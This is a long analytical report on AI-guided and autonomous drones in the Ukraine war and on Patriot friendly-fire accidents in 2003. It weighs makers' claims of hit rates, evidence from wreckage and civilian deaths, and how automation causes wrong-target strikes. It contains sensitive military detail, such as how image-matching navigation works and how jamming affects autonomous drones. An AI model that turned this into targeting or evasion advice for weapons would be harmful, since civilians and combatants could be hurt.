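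The makers and the crews may partly be describing pilots of different skill. A novice who hits the target 10 per cent of the time can gain a lot from software that does the hardest part of the flying, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use it in less than a day. An expert gains mainly where there is jamming. But the crews' evidence is no better documented than the makers', since none of these soldiers gave a count of flights and some had tried the software only a few times.

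### What guidance could have done for the Donbas team

Jajcay's record gives a rough way to test the claims. Of every 100 sorties his team flew, 37 failed because of jamming or interference, and 43 of the other 63 succeeded. If software had saved all 37 drones and they had then done as well as the rest, the number of successes would have been

43 + 37 × (43 ÷ 63) ≈ 68

This is a 1.6-fold gain, well short of fourfold. If jamming defeats a share j of sorties and guidance saves them all, the success rate rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − j). It doubles when j is 50 per cent and quadruples when j is 75 per cent. The Fourth Law's claim of a two- to fourfold gain is believable where jamming stops between half and three-quarters of all drones, or where the pilots are poor and the software also prevents many of their misses.

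Even the 68 per cent estimate holds only if every pilot marked the target before the link failed and the software never lost it. It falls quickly under less generous assumptions.

| Jammed drones whose pilot could mark the target first | Locks that hold until impact | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 68% |
| All | 80% | 63% |
| Half | All | 56% |
| Half | 80% | 53% |
| Half | Half | 49% |

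The first column matters most where front-line jammers break the link soon after launch. Other failures can break the link before the pilot marks a target. In November 2026, SpaceX's new speed limits on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission that relied on the service had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).

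The 80 per cent figure is believable if it includes duds, meaning drones that reached the target but did not explode. About 10 of Jajcay's 100 drones were duds, and without jamming and interference, 84 per cent of his drones would have reached a target (53 ÷ 63). The figure is hard to believe as a rate of successful attacks with the same warheads, because only 81 per cent would have exploded even if every drone had reached its target (43 ÷ 53). Azhnyuk spoke of drones hitting their targets, so his figure may well include duds.

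Guidance also doesn't help a drone that can't take off. A quarter of the drones delivered to the team never flew, so in the best case 100 delivered drones would have produced 51 successful attacks, up from 32. The team also refused many missions. As a share of all the missions commanders requested, successes would have risen from 20–30 per cent to 32–48 per cent. Guidance might have let the team accept some missions it refused because of jamming, but not those it refused because of darkness or fog.

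The software doesn't have to work perfectly to pay for itself. A $350 drone with a $100 module costs $450, so at a 68 per cent success rate each successful attack costs about $660, compared with about $810 for the team's unguided drones. Guidance lowers the cost per success if the rate rises above

0.43 × 450 ÷ 350 ≈ 55 per cent

Three of the five cases in the table meet that standard. A drone with a 10-kilometre fibre cable costs about $930 per success if it works 70 per cent of the time, so good guidance would also be cheaper than fibre.

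### Wide adoption in 2026, and the Hornet

Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the total, according to CSIS. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told Breaking Defense that the true number might be much higher (*Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*). This seems likely, since NORDA Dynamics alone had delivered 10,000 units by the autumn. Bondar estimated that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

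It is unclear how widely the army has adopted this guidance. DroneXL (2026) says it was standard across Ukraine's FPVs by October 2025, but a month later Hunder reported dozens of systems, some installed in thousands of drones, while Ukraine was building millions of drones a year. In September 2025 Azhnyuk expected most front-line drones to have such a system within six to nine months, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. No public count shows whether that happened.

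The systems have spread, though. About 20 brigades were using the TFL-1 when UAS Vision reported on it, and in April 2026 Ukraine approved another drone equipped with it for large-scale purchase, according to *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026). In 2024 soldiers stopped paying for guidance as soon as it disappointed them, so their continued use of the newer systems is decent evidence that the newer systems work better.

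Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, overstates the case for small FPVs by saying that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that frustrated Jajcay. Ukraine's National Guard was still flying mostly drones controlled by fibre-optic cable in September 2026. The cable is expensive and fragile, so the Guard would be unlikely to rely on it if software had made jamming harmless.

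Axe's argument is stronger for mid-range drones such as the Hornet, also made by Perennial Autonomy. The Hornet is a polystyrene aircraft with a two-metre wingspan and a 4.5-kilogram payload, and costs about $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance.

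Terminal guidance is easier on a Hornet than on an FPV, because lorries on an open road far behind the front have fewer trees to hide them and stand out better from their background. Better equipment is also easier to justify on a Hornet, since a $600 camera would add 10 per cent to its cost but nearly triple that of a $350 FPV. The Hornet also has a greater need for software that can finish an attack alone, because it can fly more than 200 kilometres, beyond the reach of an ordinary radio link.

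RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) cites analysts' assessment that drones of this class made 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, and finds that Russian jamming has not kept pace. Dividing those strikes by the 10,000 Hornets used would not give a hit rate, because the Hornets flew in later months and attacked other kinds of targets too, and outside analysts see only some of the strikes. RSIS also links the campaign to Russia's net loss of territory that May, its first monthly net loss in years. The drones probably contributed, but Russian troops had also lost access to Starlink in February.

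### Missing video, easy targets and test ranges

Pilots often cannot see whether terminal guidance worked, because the drone loses its video link before impact. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones. Video shows 40 hits and 10 misses, and the other 50 drones lose their links before impact. The unit could accurately report that 80 per cent of attacks with a known outcome succeeded, although the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. A second drone watching from above would show whether many of the other 50 hit their targets. The makers have not said how they count attacks whose outcome is unknown.

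Crews also have a reason to use guidance on easy targets. Scroll.media reports that a confirmed strike with a guided drone earns an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias (roughly $240), under the points scheme that helps units buy equipment. That is more than the module costs, so crews gain by switching on the software even for a parked truck that the pilot would have hit anyway. Such hits would raise the success rate of guided drones even though guidance made no difference.

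Early users often chose their missions carefully. In autumn 2024 Ukraine's deputy defence minister said that forces were using AI systems selectively for special operations, which tend to get the best crews and the most preparation. Skilled pilots also flew the Bumblebee in the US Army test. An official there said he wanted novices to fly it next, because its main supposed advantage is that it doesn't need an experienced pilot.

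Good results on a test range may not carry over to the front. In *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, Kohanets and Frolova report that Germany's most senior general rejected earlier claims that the HX-2, a loitering munition from the German company Helsing, performed poorly. He said it had a hit probability of more than 90 per cent in recent tests. At a Ukrainian training ground, the Kyiv Independent's reporter watched another AI-guided drone, the D4, search for a parked car. Light rain blurred its camera and sent it off course for some 20 minutes before it found the car. An FPV would probably have run out of battery by then. Bondar told the same reporter that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones, although her CSIS report is the main source for the 70 to 80 per cent figure.

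All the published claims concern hits on intended targets, and none of the makers or crews gives a rate for hits on the wrong target. Guidance may well lower that rate in some attacks, because a drone that loses its link now flies to something a person chose instead of falling at random. It could also raise the rate if the lock slips to a neighbouring vehicle. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack. A drone 400 metres away takes about 20 seconds to reach the target, and in that time a civilian car could pull up beside the target or the target's crew could climb out and surrender. Designers can make the drone break off when the image no longer closely matches the stored target, but it would then also abandon some tanks that had only driven into shadow.

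## Drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine, 2024–26

Terminal guidance needs a person to mark the target before the link breaks. Since about 2024, Ukraine and Russia have both reportedly launched some drones for which nobody marked a target. The evidence ranges from one drone maker's recollection to wreckage that reporters photographed. Neither government has published a count of what these drones attacked.

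An older claim comes from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 quadcopters had hunted retreating soldiers and that they could attack without a data link. The panel did not make clear whether the drones had chosen their own targets in that battle, or whether they had killed anyone. The manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack, and the dispute was never settled.

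### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

A clearer claim appeared on 10 June 2026 in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, where Alexander Kokhanovskyy, co-owner of a Ukrainian drone company, described a test from about mid-2024. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in the Donetsk region. They then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which an onboard program searched for targets by itself.

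The drones had no video feed or any other link, so nobody saw what they did. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that the company later sent piloted drones, which found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Both armies were fighting over the area, and finding the bodies does not show which weapon killed the soldiers.

If the drones caused all of this, at most three of the ten succeeded, or fewer if one explosion killed both soldiers. The inspection may have missed some hits, since survivors could have carried other casualties away. Even so, Kokhanovskyy went far beyond his own result when he said of the mode, "we know everything will be dead". At the success rate in Jajcay's record, ten piloted FPVs would have made about four successful attacks.

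The other seven or more drones are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, found nothing or attacked something outside the area that the company inspected. Kokhanovskyy did not explain how they navigated. If they estimated their position only from speed and heading, an undetected wind of 2 metres a second would have carried them off course by

2 × 600 = 1,200 metres

in ten minutes. Near a front line, that error could put a drone that attacks everything it finds above its own side's trenches. Even in the right place, software that recognises people and vehicles would also have to recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier, or a civilian who had stayed behind.

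Kokhanovskyy sells drones, which is a reason for caution, but his story is awkward for Ukraine, which officially forbids AI from making the final decision to attack people. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* calls it the most compelling evidence yet that software alone had decided to kill someone. That may have been true in June, but the evidence is still one man's account, and Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about it.

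Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test. He says restrictions stopped the project, but an academic interviewed by New Scientist thought the test must have shown that keeping people in control works better. The ten drones hit two soldiers and a truck, which is at least consistent with the academic's explanation.

### The V2U loses its modem

The evidence for Russia's V2U is stronger because Ukraine has recovered many of these drones. The V2U is a small loitering munition with a propeller and a warhead of about three kilograms. Khomenko, in *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control*, described what seems to be an early version, first seen in attacks on Sumy in February 2025. It contained a 14-megapixel camera, a laser rangefinder, an Nvidia Jetson computer and more than 100 gigabytes of stored images. It also had 3G modems that could have let an operator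 control it over the mobile phone network. Despite the headline, Khomenko wrote only that the drone could potentially select targets without a person.

By mid-May 2025 Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2U drones a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who had examined some of them. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) cites him as saying that Russia was training the drones' software as it used them.

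V2U drones recovered in June and July 2025 still had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no external link of any kind, according to Bondar's CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system in combat and continues to develop it despite civilian casualties.

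"Likely" is the right word, because each part in the wreckage supports only part of that conclusion.

| What investigators find | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna or modem in an intact drone | Nobody could steer it or call it off after launch | Whether it picked a target or flew to a fixed point |
| Camera and stored terrain images | It could navigate without satellites | Whether the camera also looked for targets |
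| Nvidia Jetson computer | It had enough computing power to recognise objects | Which program was running |
| List of target types in the code | The software could recognise those objects | Whether recognition steered this particular attack |

The missing modem rules out a remote pilot, but a person could still have entered a building's coordinates before launch, and the drone could have used its camera only to get there, as a cruise missile does. The case that V2Us choose their own targets therefore depends on their software and how they behave in flight.

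Bondar's main example of drones selecting a target as a group is an incident from May 2025. Seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. But V2Us recovered that summer still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the seven in May. An observer on the ground also couldn't have known the planned route. The incident is much weaker evidence than the wreckage from that autumn.

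The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available program that draws a box around each object it finds and labels it with a category, such as "truck", and a confidence score. But Bondar writes that the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category. Either kind of software could select targets, but they would make different errors. A program well trained to categorise objects might tell a bus from an army lorry most of the time, while one that looked for contrast and movement would attack whichever it detected first.

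V2Us sometimes fly in groups of six or seven with distinctive marks painted on their wings. Bondar suggests that each drone's camera recognises the others by these marks, which would let them coordinate without radio, but she can't confirm it. The marks might just help ground crews tell the drones apart.

### How a drone navigates by pictures

A drone can use a camera to navigate across a jammed area without target recognition. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of the ground along the route, each tied to map coordinates. In flight, the drone estimates its position from its speed, heading and the time since its last fix. Its camera photographs the ground, and the software rotates and scales the photograph to match the stored picture. To do this, the software needs the drone's height, which the V2U measures with a laser.

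The software then slides the photograph across the stored picture, scoring the match at each position. A common score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²)

where a is the brightness of a point in the stored picture, b is the brightness of the matching point in the photograph, and ā and b̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the two patterns are the same, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated. The position with the highest score becomes the drone's new estimate, and the autopilot corrects its course.

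Thin haze does little harm because it weakens all differences in brightness equally, so the correlation r stays at 1. Snow does much more harm because it changes the pattern, for example when the stored picture dates from summer and crews have since cleared snow from the road.

| Surface | Brightness in the stored picture | Brightness after snow |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 90 | 230 |
| Road | 130 | 90 |
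| Roof | 160 | 230 |
| Wood | 40 | 70 |

The road was brighter than the field but is now much darker. The score at the correct position falls from 1 to about 0.51, and another stretch of snowy ground may well score higher.

The season matters even without snow, because trees lose their leaves, farmers plough their fields and shadows change length. At midday in late June, the sun over Kyiv is about 63 degrees above the horizon and a 20-metre building casts a shadow of about 10 metres. In late December the sun reaches only 16 degrees, and the shadow is about 69 metres long, enough to cover a street and the building opposite.

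An ordinary camera records little of unlit ground at night. A thermal camera still works, but its image may look quite unlike a daytime photograph because it shows a pattern of warm and cold surfaces. Cloud below the drone hides the ground. Even when clearly visible, a lake or a wide snowfield has nothing distinctive for the software to match, and rows of identical apartment blocks may match several places equally well.

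Without a match, the drone has to rely on its estimated position, and small errors grow. If its heading is wrong by one degree, after 20 kilometres it is off course by

20,000 × tan 1° ≈ 350 metres

A better compass would reduce this error. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes a sensor for the Earth's magnetic field that Ukrainian researchers had just found in a Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed. They suspected that it kept the drone on course under jamming but were still investigating.

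A false match is worse than no match because the software then outputs a wrong position with high confidence. A spoofed satellite receiver makes the same error, but a false match requires no enemy transmission.

In *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026) trace this method of navigation to American Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s. The unit that does this on Russia's Kh-101 missile weighs about 20 kilograms and uses an Intel 386 processor. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work. Russia has built one into its Susanin module, which it fits to Geran-4, Geran-5 and Molniya drones. Some Gerans navigate by Google map imagery, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026).

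According to the investigation, such small computers are enough for navigation and for steering towards a target an operator has chosen. Detecting and classifying targets takes a more expensive computer, such as a Jetson. Kryzhanivska blurs this distinction when summarising the study, suggesting that a $100 computer runs everything up to target selection. A Susanin module in a wreck is evidence that the drone could navigate under jamming, but the module alone does not show that the drone chose what to hit.

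### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a large city in south-eastern Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The drones were Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing aircraft made largely of foam and plywood. Bondar explains that the operator of an ordinary Molniya marks a target, and simple software keeps the drone locked on to it if the link fails. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, so converting even a small share of them would produce many autonomous weapons.

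The New York Times examined the attack with Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators, and Meduza summarised its findings. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The wrecks had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for an operator's link. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the fatal drone was not encrypted, which let experts see its stored terrain images and, in the code, the types of target it could recognise.

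Based on the parts and code, investigators believe that a person programmed each drone to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station, and that the software then picked the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank. Officials showed reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, but the newspaper's article has no picture of the fatal drone's wreckage.

In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip in a recovered Molniya. Beskrestnov had inferred that the drone was autonomous partly because its camera and computer resembled the V2U's. Reporters have since photographed the computers, which largely settles what hardware the drones carry. The list of target types still depends on Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian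 attacks on civilians and have not released the code for others to check.

Even if their account is entirely correct, it is debatable whether the drone chose its own target, as the headline *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) states. If somebody in the Russian forces selected the petrol station and the software selected a tank inside it, the software chose only where on the target to strike, which is close to terminal guidance. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it detected in the city, it was an autonomous weapon by the US definition. The published evidence does not show which instruction the drone had.

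How to count the deaths of three civilians at a petrol station also depends on whether a person sent the drone there. If so, the software may have worked exactly as its designers intended, and the strike would be evidence of Russian targeting decisions but little evidence of how often recognition software makes mistakes.

Ukraine says Russia has tested drones that choose their own targets over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is also testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

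### Kyiv in early December 2026

In late August 2026, Russia began attacking Kyiv by day as well as by night, using jet-powered drones that are faster and harder to shoot down than ordinary Shaheds. Meduza's *Russia is wearing down Kyiv’s air defenses with near-daily drone attacks* (2026) reports 13 residents killed and more than 160 injured between 22 and 28 September.

On the afternoon of 2 December a jet-powered drone hit a car park beside the National Opera and damaged the German embassy opposite. Attacks across Kyiv killed at least nine people and injured 49 that day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. The next day, the Financial Times reported, one drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in the Obolon district, killing at least four people, and another killed one person in an apartment block.

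On 2 December Beskrestnov, who now advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said Kyiv had one "dome" of jamming against satellite guidance and another against radio control, so the drones that got through were guiding themselves and hitting the city practically "at random". He told the Financial Times that a drone thrown off by jamming normally keeps searching for a target while it has fuel, but that one programmed differently will strike anywhere.

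His explanation is plausible, but UNITED24 Media took it from a Facebook post that gave no details of any wreckage. The strikes could also have had other causes.

Russia may have aimed at the city centre on purpose. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, told the Financial Times that Russia had rarely attacked the government and diplomatic quarter by day before September. He sees the change as a shift in tactics and a greater willingness to take risks. The head of the Ukrainian president's office accused Russia of openly targeting embassies. Radio Svoboda reports that the Institute for the Study of War has pointed out that Russia adapted drones in the past to do more harm to civilians. With image-based navigation, a drone could fly through both of Kyiv's jamming domes to preset coordinates at the opera house without choosing its own target.

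A rough calculation supports some deliberate aim. About 60 to 65 jet-powered drones flew at Kyiv in daylight over two days around that time, according to an analyst cited by Kryzhanivska. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, says its forces now shoot down 80 per cent of such drones, reports Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. About 13 would then get through. Kyiv covers some 840 square kilometres. If those 13 fell anywhere in the city with equal probability, the chance of at least one landing in a central district of 5 square kilometres would be

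1 − (1 − 5 ÷ 840)¹³ ≈ 7 per cent

Damage to multiple diplomatic buildings over several weeks is harder to explain by chance than a single hit would be. But falling debris caused some of it, probably including the damage to the British ambassador's residence.

Navigation errors could produce the same scattered hits. In December the sun is low and snow may cover the ground, so a drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored summer images could mistake its position and fly to the wrong street.

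These explanations can all be partly true. Most likely, Russian planners choose the city and often the district, while software, a poor match or a collision with an interceptor determines which building the drone hits. If so, only the last few hundred metres of the flight could be called random, because planners still chose to send an explosive drone over a crowded city in the middle of the day.

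The daytime timing also has several possible explanations. Ivan Luzghin, the analyst whose count Kryzhanivska cites, thinks Russia is using Kyiv as a test range for optical guidance. The simplest explanation is that an ordinary camera needs daylight. Daytime raids also wear down air defence crews and disrupt life in the city, and Russia would have those motives whatever guidance its drones used.

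### What jamming does to a drone that keeps searching

Jamming still affects these weapons. An FPV drone that loses its link usually crashes, often in a field. A Shahed that depends on satellite navigation may drift off course and miss the power station it was aimed at. A drone that can search for its own target may also miss the power station, but it keeps searching, possibly over apartment blocks. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be*, reports Beskrestnov's view that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them.

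Searching for longer makes a wrong strike more likely. Suppose a jammed drone flies at 50 metres a second with ten minutes of fuel left, and its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide. It can search 30 kilometres of that strip, or 15 square kilometres. If the city has on average one object per 10 square kilometres that the software would mistake for its target, the chance that the drone meets at least one is

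1 − e^(−15 ÷ 10) ≈ 78 per cent

If jamming had not thrown the drone off and it had needed to search only one square kilometre, the chance would have been about 10 per cent. The recognition software is equally accurate in both cases, but searching a larger area gives it more opportunities to be wrong.

A designer could limit this by making the drone crash in open country, or stay unarmed, if it doesn't find its target within a set area. Fewer missions would then succeed, so an attacker who doesn't mind hitting the wrong building has little reason to add such a limit.

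Jamming may protect a power station or command post but shift some of the danger to people living nearby. Shooting the drone down is better, though debris still falls, and the missiles that work against jet-powered drones are all imported, according to Beskrestnov. Researchers at a Ukrainian defence ministry institute told Laichter that developing a new electronic countermeasure usually takes four to six months, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three.

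### Errors that nobody records

Ukraine could count more than 800,000 drone strikes in 2025 because its pilots had video, which a drone without a link to its pilot can't send. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that attacks by such drones may leave no operator logs or footage. Without those records, it is hard to check whether an attack was lawful, and anyone responsible can easily deny that something went wrong.

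The surviving wreckage is a biased sample. Most of the data investigators can read comes from drones that failed to explode or that Ukraine brought down, because a drone that explodes as intended usually destroys its own memory. Investigators can then see where it struck, and sometimes whom it killed, but not what its software had identified there. If it hit a bus, they can't tell whether it misidentified the bus as an army lorry, was set to attack any large vehicle, or was aiming at the building behind.

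The army that launched the drone may know even less about why it hit a particular target. Luzghin believes that Russia uses videos that residents post online to study the results of its Kyiv strikes. Those videos would show an explosion at a shopping centre, but not why the drone went there. Few people film and post near the front, so the army lacks even that source there.

This also raises doubts about the claim that Russia trains its software with each attack. Early V2Us had modems and could have sent pictures back, but later ones can't, so Russia would learn nothing directly from a drone that exploded. It may learn more from a reconnaissance version that Bondar describes, which carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. A recovered drone could show what its software detected, including the errors it would have made if armed.

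Without such records, nobody can calculate the mission success rate or the wrong-target rate, and armies may be tempted to make up for errors by launching more drones. This can achieve the required number of hits, but it also increases the number of strikes on wrong targets. AIN and Molfar remark that even if the algorithms were wrong 25 per cent of the time, the number of cheap drones would cancel out the weakness. At that error rate, an army that needs 75 hits can launch 100 drones. But if every error is a strike on something else, those 100 drones also produce 25 wrong hits, and 400 drones produce 300 intended hits and 100 wrong ones.

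## The Patriot missile system in 2003: automated firing on friendly aircraft

Three friendly-fire accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq involved Patriot, a US air defence system that can fire automatically. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between those dates, a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The American and British governments investigated the accidents and published summaries, so the record is much better than it is for autonomous drones in Ukraine. Those drones send back no video, so outsiders can seldom find out why one hit a particular target.

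### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers watch symbols on screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

The radar measures an object's position repeatedly, and a computer combines the measurements into a track showing the object's speed, height and direction, then compares the track with stored rules for each kind of threat. Gravity largely fixes a ballistic missile's path once its engine stops, so the computer can also predict where it will land. Patriot crews held fire on six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

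The battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder gives no answer, and neither does an enemy missile.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. Engineers took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot intercepts missiles at much lower altitudes, where far more objects can be mistaken for one, and the Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode. The guidance changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. By 2002, Army guidance made it the default, according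 to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET.

### The Tornado and the missing communications equipment

Patriot's mission in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew fired on a Tornado returning from Iraq as it descended towards a base in Kuwait. The crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they received no answer to their IFF query. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

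A British board of inquiry found eight contributory factors. One was that the computer's rules for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. For example, a rule that flagged anything descending towards the radar at 200 to 1,000 metres a second without an IFF reply would also flag a jet descending at 220. If Iraq's missiles all flew faster than 500 metres a second, a rule that started at 500 would not flag the jet. These figures are illustrative because the real thresholds are not public, but the board thought the thresholds should have reflected the known Iraqi threat.

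The Tornado's transponder had passed a ground check, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the crew did not know they needed them.

Missing equipment made the mistake harder to catch. The battery's communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider airspace, and the board thought that seeing it would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. In Ukraine, missing supplies have mostly kept weapons from being used, but here the late delivery left the battery able to fire while making it harder for the crew to identify friendly aircraft.

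The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board suspected that the battery's isolation had made the codes harder to obtain. The codes might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could have stopped its transponder from replying in any mode.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command found no negligence. But the British board faulted the training, which had taught crews to engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

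### The F-16, and an order that fired two missiles

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired at the battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile system, according to AP's *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, says the F-16 destroyed the battery. However, NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of a press report on the official findings, mentions only a damaged radar.

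Pilots already feared Patriot missiles. Lieutenant Nathan White, an F/A-18 pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding them was one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003).

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby because they wanted each target checked again before firing. The computer could still track targets in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

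On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, where White was flying back to his aircraft carrier. Hawley recounts that an officer at the battalion's command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready had the same effect as ordering it to fire. According to Hawley, there was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found White's jet instead.

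In its slightly different summary, Central Command said that soldiers mistook the jet itself for a missile. *Machine Failing* offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track.

This interference also made agreement between batteries misleading. Two batteries and the command centre all reported a missile, which left their operators "increasingly confident", according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If interference between two radars causes an error, both are likely to make it together, so the second report adds almost no evidence. If their errors were independent, and each radar mislabelled one aircraft in 1,000, both would mislabel the same aircraft only once in a million.

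*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds details from a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot unit. The track had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. Another page on the screen would have shown whether the target was flying as fast as a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. Some of this comes from unnamed Army sources, and Riggs's claim that the Tornado appeared as a cruise missile conflicts with the official findings. But Riggs saw false tracks himself in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, a contractor from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers said they had nearly brought down a Navy jet.

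In a leaked briefing cited by Riggs, the Army acknowledged that a battery in Jordan had encountered the same problem earlier and that nobody had told some units in Kuwait. None of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working when White died, so an exact reconstruction was nearly impossible. Soldiers had complained that the recorders often broke and that spares were scarce.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

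The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, or over 4,500 friendly flights for each missile engaged. Even a very low misclassification rate could therefore produce many false alarms. The table assumes that the computer recognised all nine missiles.

| Friendly flights mislabelled as missiles | False alarms | Share of all missile alarms that are false |
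|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 10% |

Patriot shot down two aircraft in 41,000 friendly flights, or one in 20,500. But it made only 11 engagements, so those two were 18 per cent of the total. With so few engagements, the underlying wrong-target rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent, but that figure includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

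The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had successfully intercepted eight of the nine missiles it engaged, and probably the ninth. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistaken engagements would have been only 0.2 per cent of the total. The Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit such heavy missile attacks, but found it poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

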